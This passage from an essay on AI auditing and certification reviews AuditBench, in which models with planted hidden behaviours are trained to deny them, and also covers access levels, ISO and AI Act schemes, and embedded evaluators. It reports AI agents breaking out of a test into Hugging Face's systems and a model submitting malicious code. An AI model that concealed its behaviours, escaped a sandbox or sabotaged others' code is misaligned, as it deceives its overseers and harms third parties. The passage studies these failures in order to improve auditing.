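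This result is encouraging for auditors with good access, but the audit involved only one model and four teams. The design also doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, because the same three teams had both. The audit can't be repeated with the same teams once they know the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the teams with a software agent, a language model that plans and carries out an investigation. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained every model not to admit to the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then submitted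 ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
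| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Someone else writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Stored test conversations | The agent reads 50 conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes to the activations push the model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model, but they depend on a second language model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat. When the agent had to write its own prompts for text completion, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs. A capable tool is therefore not enough, as the experiments in which data scientists misread SHAP plots also showed.

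Tools that use activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on average lowered it on the hardest. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 when it used prefilling with generated prompts. For another behaviour, praising only researchers from Anthropic, none of the activation tools helped, but the agent found it almost every time with user sampling.

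How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Audits succeeded an average of 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and received the milder training against confessions. The average fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stricter training, and no tool beat ordinary chat on these models by more than about two percentage points.

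At these detection rates, a clean result can prove little. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and her method never flags a model without one. If the method finds 86.6% of flaws, as text completion did on the easiest models, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to 12%. If it finds 22.2%, the probability only falls to 44%. In a real audit, nobody knows how a flaw got into the model, so the auditor doesn't know which detection rate applies.

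AuditBench doesn't measure how often an auditor reports faults in a sound model, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent knows there is something to find. With ten guesses, an agent could name several faults in a model that has none. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have. As with the saliency maps, a certifier needs sound models in the comparison to distinguish a method that detects real faults from one that reports faults in any model. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the current best models, so a newer agent would probably find more.

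Newer tools may do better too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents use a natural language autoencoder to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents beat the alternatives and could succeed without access to the training data, which the successful teams in 2025 had. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining and found that this helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. The comparison requires the weights of both versions, which a provider would have but might not share. Companies have also started to test their own audit procedures. Anthropic reports on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, though a model that did so subtly would be a harder test.

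### What an auditor can establish with each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. It distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access allows an auditor only to submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the model's weights and activations, and outside-the-box access covers information such as code, training data and internal test results. Later audits support much of the argument but also show how much auditors can learn from outputs alone.

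| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether the model's decision changes when she changes the postcode | Behaviour on inputs that she didn't think of |
| Outputs and full reasoning text | Which considerations the model wrote down | Causes that it didn't write down |
| Weights and activations | Whether the model holds information that it doesn't express | How the model came to be this way |
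| Documents, data and staff | How the provider trained and tested the model, and who approved it | Whether the account is accurate, unless she can also test the model |

"Outputs" covers a wide range of access. The best tools in AuditBench count as black-box, but a customer of a chat service often cannot write the beginning of the model's answer or turn off the chat format. An auditor with "black-box access" could therefore have a success rate of 35.5% or 58.0%, depending on which of these the provider allows. Access to reasoning text also varies. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full text, but some providers show customers only a summary.

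Auditors also can't settle every question by testing outputs. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, then check that it can no longer answer questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model with hidden knowledge would pass this check, although someone might later recover the knowledge.

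Auditors who can inspect a model's internals still need documentation of how it was trained. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without detailed information about the training. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the autoencoders helped trace unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data, which somebody with access to the data could then correct.

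Time with a company's staff doesn't replace being able to run the model. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a personal blog post based on the published reports, investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but could not query the main model involved. They could read what the agents had written, but could not change one fact and run the episode again. AISI could do that with Mythos 5, and its most informative results came from those reruns.

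An auditor therefore benefits most from combining kinds of access, which is one reason some AI companies have let in independent assessors. If she can have only one kind, the right choice depends on what she wants to find out. She can check whether Anna's bank refuses people because of their postcodes from outputs alone, as long as she can submit thousands of applications. She would be more likely to find a fault that nobody has thought of if she also had the training data and the weights.

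For now, white-box tools mostly help an auditor decide where to look. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work but now concentrates on research that could help safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has proved tractable. Anthropic is starting to base monitors of its production models on such translations, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

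A monitor can be useful even if it is too unreliable for certification. If a translation suggested that the bank's model was representing Anna's address internally, the monitor could send her application to a loan officer, who would need only a few minutes to check a false alarm. But the auditor would have to change the postcode and run the application again before reporting that the model refused Anna because of her address.

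## Certification and assurance schemes in practice

Anna's bank could obtain an AI certificate today without anyone rerunning her application. The best-known certificate covers the bank as an organisation. Its auditors examine how the bank manages its models, and they can finish without checking whether the reasons in any letter are true.

### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must identify the risks of its models, assess how they affect people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, including some for technical documentation, event logs and information for users. The organisation decides which controls it needs and records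 its reasons for leaving out the rest.

Under this standard, an explanation is mainly evidence that staff follow a procedure. If the bank's procedure requires every refusal letter to name a change that would have reversed the decision, an auditor only has to check that a sample of letters does so. Every letter could leave out postcode, because the standard doesn't define a main reason or set a minimum level of faithfulness.

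ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that are specific to AI, such as what auditors must know about the technology. It adds these to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier first reviews the bank's documents and then checks whether the bank follows them in practice. The certificate lasts three years, during which the bank will use 36 versions of its model if it refits the model every month. The certifier carries out surveillance audits during this period.

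Under the general standard, certifiers must not let clients use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product conforms. The bank could say on its website that its AI management system is certified, but it would break the rules if it printed the mark under the reasons in Anna's letter.

A certified organisation can still have a model that behaves badly. Schellman, an assessment firm, certified Anthropic's AI management system in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project during the AISI hacking exercise. Nobody had certified Mythos 5, which didn't exist at the time of the first audit, so the incident doesn't prove that the auditors made a mistake. But a customer could have inferred very little about that model from the certificate.

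Outsiders can't easily tell how strict certification audits are. Certifiers usually disclose who holds a certificate and what it covers, but not the audit report, and organisations that fail have no reason to announce it. Readers can at least check the scope, which matters because a bank's certificate could cover its customer-service chatbot but leave out lending.

### Products under the AI Act

Conformity assessment under the AI Act concerns a particular high-risk system, which is closer to what Anna needs. The type of system determines who carries out the assessment.

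| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if it does not or cannot | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

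Anna's bank would therefore assess its own credit model. This procedure, called *internal control*, requires the bank to check its quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it designed and monitors the model as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system. The mark would mean that the bank believes the model complies, though nobody outside the bank may have read the documentation.

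A notified body has much better evidence, because it can look at the training data, demand further tests or run its own, and, if nothing else is sufficient, examine the trained model and its parameters. If the rules applied today, a provider of facial recognition would have to accept this scrutiny, because the only harmonised standard so far covers quality management. A lender would not have to, even though a refused loan can affect someone's life at least as much as a failed face match.

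A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider specified them in advance in the documentation. A bank might argue that this exemption covers a monthly refit. Nobody can judge yet how well either procedure works, because the rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027.

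### National and sector schemes

Malta set up a state scheme for AI assurance well before the AI Act. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the first national AI assurance framework that an authority with legal powers has put into practice. This is the organisers' own account, since three of the paper's six authors held senior posts at that authority, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, and two worked for the professional services firm KPMG.

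The scheme is voluntary unless another authority makes it compulsory for its sector. Ellul and colleagues explain why with the example of credit scoring. They argue that discrimination is equally wrong whether a clerk or a program does it, so credit law should forbid it and the financial regulator should decide whether lenders need a technology audit. This avoids having to define AI, but a lender would need an audit only if the regulator thought to require one.

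Malta has two types of audit. Type 1 examines the design of a system and its controls at one point in time, while Type 2 examines whether the controls worked over a period. At Anna's bank, a Type 1 auditor could confirm that the software can log the comparison group behind each letter. A Type 2 auditor could check six months of refusals to see whether the software had logged the group each time, which would be much more useful to someone disputing a letter from that period.

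The scheme also includes a "harness", a set of checks that keep a running system within stated bounds whatever it has learned. The bank's harness could rerun every refused application with an average postcode and send it to a loan officer if the decision changed. With the current model, this would happen for 11% of refusals.

Ellul and colleagues give two examples of authorities that required an audit, one for a COVID-19 tracing app and one for cryptocurrency businesses. The examples show that a regulator can impose such audits. Neither needs machine learning, so they do not show whether the auditors would find a fault in a trained model.

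In the 2021 white paper *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, the testing and certification group TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz proposed an audit in which the provider specifies where people will use the product and how well it must perform there. The auditor then tests on independent data whether the product meets that requirement. An explanation can help the auditor understand a failure, but it doesn't replace the test. The audit catalogue also covers software security, data quality, data protection and ethics.

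The proposal is for low-risk applications, which probably excludes lending. Lending would also be hard to test this way, because the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. The model could also predict repayment well enough to pass while relying on postcode, unless the requirements limited this.

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* puts testing first, while *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, by Brajovic and colleagues, starts with documentation. Its four cards cover the use case, the data, the model and its operation, in the order of development. The AI Assessment Catalog, a longer German guide with more than 100 pages, arranges its measures under six kinds of risk. A developer who wants everything about data therefore has to look in six places in the catalog, but on only one of the cards.

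Brajovic and colleagues tried the cards on three use cases and revised them after feedback from developers and from employees affected by the systems. They also interviewed certification bodies. The employees mainly wanted to take part in development so that they could see for themselves that a system worked, and they wanted reasons they could understand. Such feedback can make a card clearer and more complete, but it doesn't show whether a certifier would notice a false entry. To test this, someone would have to plant errors in the cards, as researchers plant flaws in language models for blind audits.

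The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators from *operational* explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers. Engineers can spend days on a detailed analysis, and investigators need recorded data to reconstruct what happened. A pilot needs a short, relevant explanation while there is still time to act. The agency can require both kinds because aircraft need its approval before they fly.

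Anna's bank could divide its explanations the same way. It would store the full Shapley values and their settings for auditors, and show the loan officer one sentence: "This applicant would have been approved at an average address." The officer could act on that sentence, and an auditor could check it against the stored record.

AI Verify is a free toolkit that Singapore's government launched in 2022 for companies that want to test their own models. It combines questions about a company's procedures with technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. The explainability test uses SHAP to show which inputs affect the output most, but it has no pass mark. A bank that tested its lending model, for example, might get a chart showing that postcode affects the output half as much as income does. Anyone who read the report would learn that the model uses postcodes, which they could not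 learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### Assessors inside AI companies

No certification scheme covers the most advanced AI models, but some of their developers have recently let outside assessors into their offices. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight:

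- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks these controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and certified Anthropic, so clearer rules could bring it business. The criticism is still right, because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

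According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor who started on 31 December could therefore spend a month without standards to audit against, and the companies would write those standards themselves. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

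Anthropic and OpenAI have started embedding outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors.

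The table compares three of these arrangements with the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The details for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Access | Time | Publication |
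|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Over eleven weeks for the first assessment | METR publishes, and can disclose that Anthropic redacted something |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Limited access to training, evaluations and internal use | Four months | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Findings for the company and the public |
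| The open letter | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Not specified | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redaction for a few stated reasons |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the actual programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's promise. Anthropic gives METR more access and more freedom to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

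These assessors rely mostly on internal documents, data, tests and conversations with staff. Apollo Research will also examine whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its own controls, which should help auditors judge how far they can trust reasoning text as evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

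Outsiders can't check most of the basis for this estimate. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping confidential details from speeding up its rivals. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

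METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor that publishes a disagreement is more credible than one that has never found a fault, such as the New York auditor with no published failures. But this disagreement was mild, and it doesn't show what would happen if METR found something that could delay a product.

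### Who pays and who accredits

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses the certifier and pays for the audit, so a strict certifier can lose the client to a more lenient one. Accreditation is supposed to limit this, because a certifier that approves everyone could lose its accreditation. Each EU country has a single accreditation body, which works on a non-profit basis and may not compete with those of other countries, so a certifier can't easily choose a lenient one. The White House accord does not require its assessors to be accredited.

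According to Bot Mutiny, METR received no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. This removes one incentive to please the company, but METR still depends on it for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no powers that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up an audit.

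Gyges wrote this before Anthropic announced the access. METR's public disagreement is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but the redactions support the point about power, since Anthropic decided which evidence the public would see.

The open letter proposes that companies should not own their assessors, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also proposes that assessors have funding that continues after an unflattering report, and reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Many signatories work for organisations that carry out evaluations, so they would benefit from these terms. Three of them hold senior posts at Transluce, which agreed two months after the letter to a six-week pilot covering one part of OpenAI's work. They may see the pilot as a first step, but it suggests that the companies have the stronger bargaining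 position.

Desai recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they begin, use defined criteria and accept independent quality reviews. Desai also welcomes a new American service that combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are a big improvement on a single test, but a bank that refits its model monthly would still use two untested versions each quarter.

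A scheme can satisfy its paying clients and still be of little use to people like Anna. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments may protect AI companies more than people. For example, the bank could answer a complaint by pointing to a favourable report, even if the assessor had never looked at a refusal letter.

The British government has treated assurance partly as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department expects this contribution to grow by about 30% a year, to £18.8 billion by 2035, if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Independent assessors are a relatively small part of the market.

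The roadmap included plans for an £11 million innovation fund, and for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, which could later support professional certification. A code of ethics would help an assessor who came under pressure to soften a report, but the client would still choose and pay the assessor. The government that published the roadmap has also since left office.

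### A worked assurance case about postcodes

Suppose a journalist accuses a bank of refusing applicants because of where they live. The bank hires a certifier and offers an assurance case for the claim that "postcode does not decide outcomes". The certifier and the bank first agree on a testable version of the claim: replacing a refused applicant's postcode with an average one changes the decision in no more than 1% of cases.

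The bank then presents its evidence.

| Step in the bank's argument | Evidence | Kind of explanation | What the certifier finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | Model card and event log | Documentary | True, because logged applications get the same scores again |
| The model mostly compares income with debt | A surrogate that does only this and agrees with 89% of decisions | Global | True, but the other 11% are the people whose postcodes decided the outcome |
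| Postcode contributes little to a refusal | Shapley values for Anna's first refusal, with −0.5 out of −4.5 for postcode | Local | True for that refusal, but postcode accounts for all of her second one |
| Refused applicants can qualify without moving | Letters that name a higher income | Counterfactual | True, but irrelevant to whether postcode caused the refusal |

Everything in the bank's evidence is accurate, but the claim is false. The certifier draws 300 refusals at random from the log, replaces each postcode with an average one and runs the model again. About 32 decisions change, whereas she would expect at most about 3 to change if the claim were true.

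The bank's mistake was to select convenient explanations, since each kind of explanation could have revealed the problem. The full formula gives postcode half the weight of income. Calculating Shapley values for all refusals, compared with all applicants, would have produced many results like Anna's second one. The rerun produces counterfactual explanations, but the certifier chooses what to change. The model card already reported the gap in approval rates between postcodes, which should have made the bank doubt its claim before it hired anyone.

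Suppose the bank removes postcode from the formula. Anna's second application, with exactly average income and debt, scores 0 and succeeds, while her first scores −4 and still fails. The certifier can confirm from the formula that no decision depends on postcode. If the new model were a neural network that still received the postcode, the certifier would have to rerun applications with different postcodes instead. If none of 300 randomly chosen refusals changed, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all refusals would.

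The bank's original claim was about outcomes, which also depend on loan officers, who can override the model. Suppose the log shows that officers reverse 5% of refusals in the safer half of postcodes and 1% in the riskier half. They may have good reasons, but the certifier can't find those reasons by testing the model and would need to read the files and interview staff.

Income could also act as a proxy for postcode. If it correlated strongly enough with postcode risk, approval rates would differ between postcodes as much as before, and Anna's neighbours might reasonably say that their postcodes still affect their chances of approval. No explanation of the model can show whether the bank is right to rely so heavily on income.

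If the officers' decisions were unrelated to postcodes, the certifier could sign this statement: "Version 3 of the personal loan model does not use postcode. We reviewed the loan officers' decisions from January to March and found no sign that the officers used it. Approval rates still differ between postcodes because incomes differ." The bank would probably prefer to advertise that "postcode does not decide outcomes", but a careful certifier would not let it use her name with that claim.
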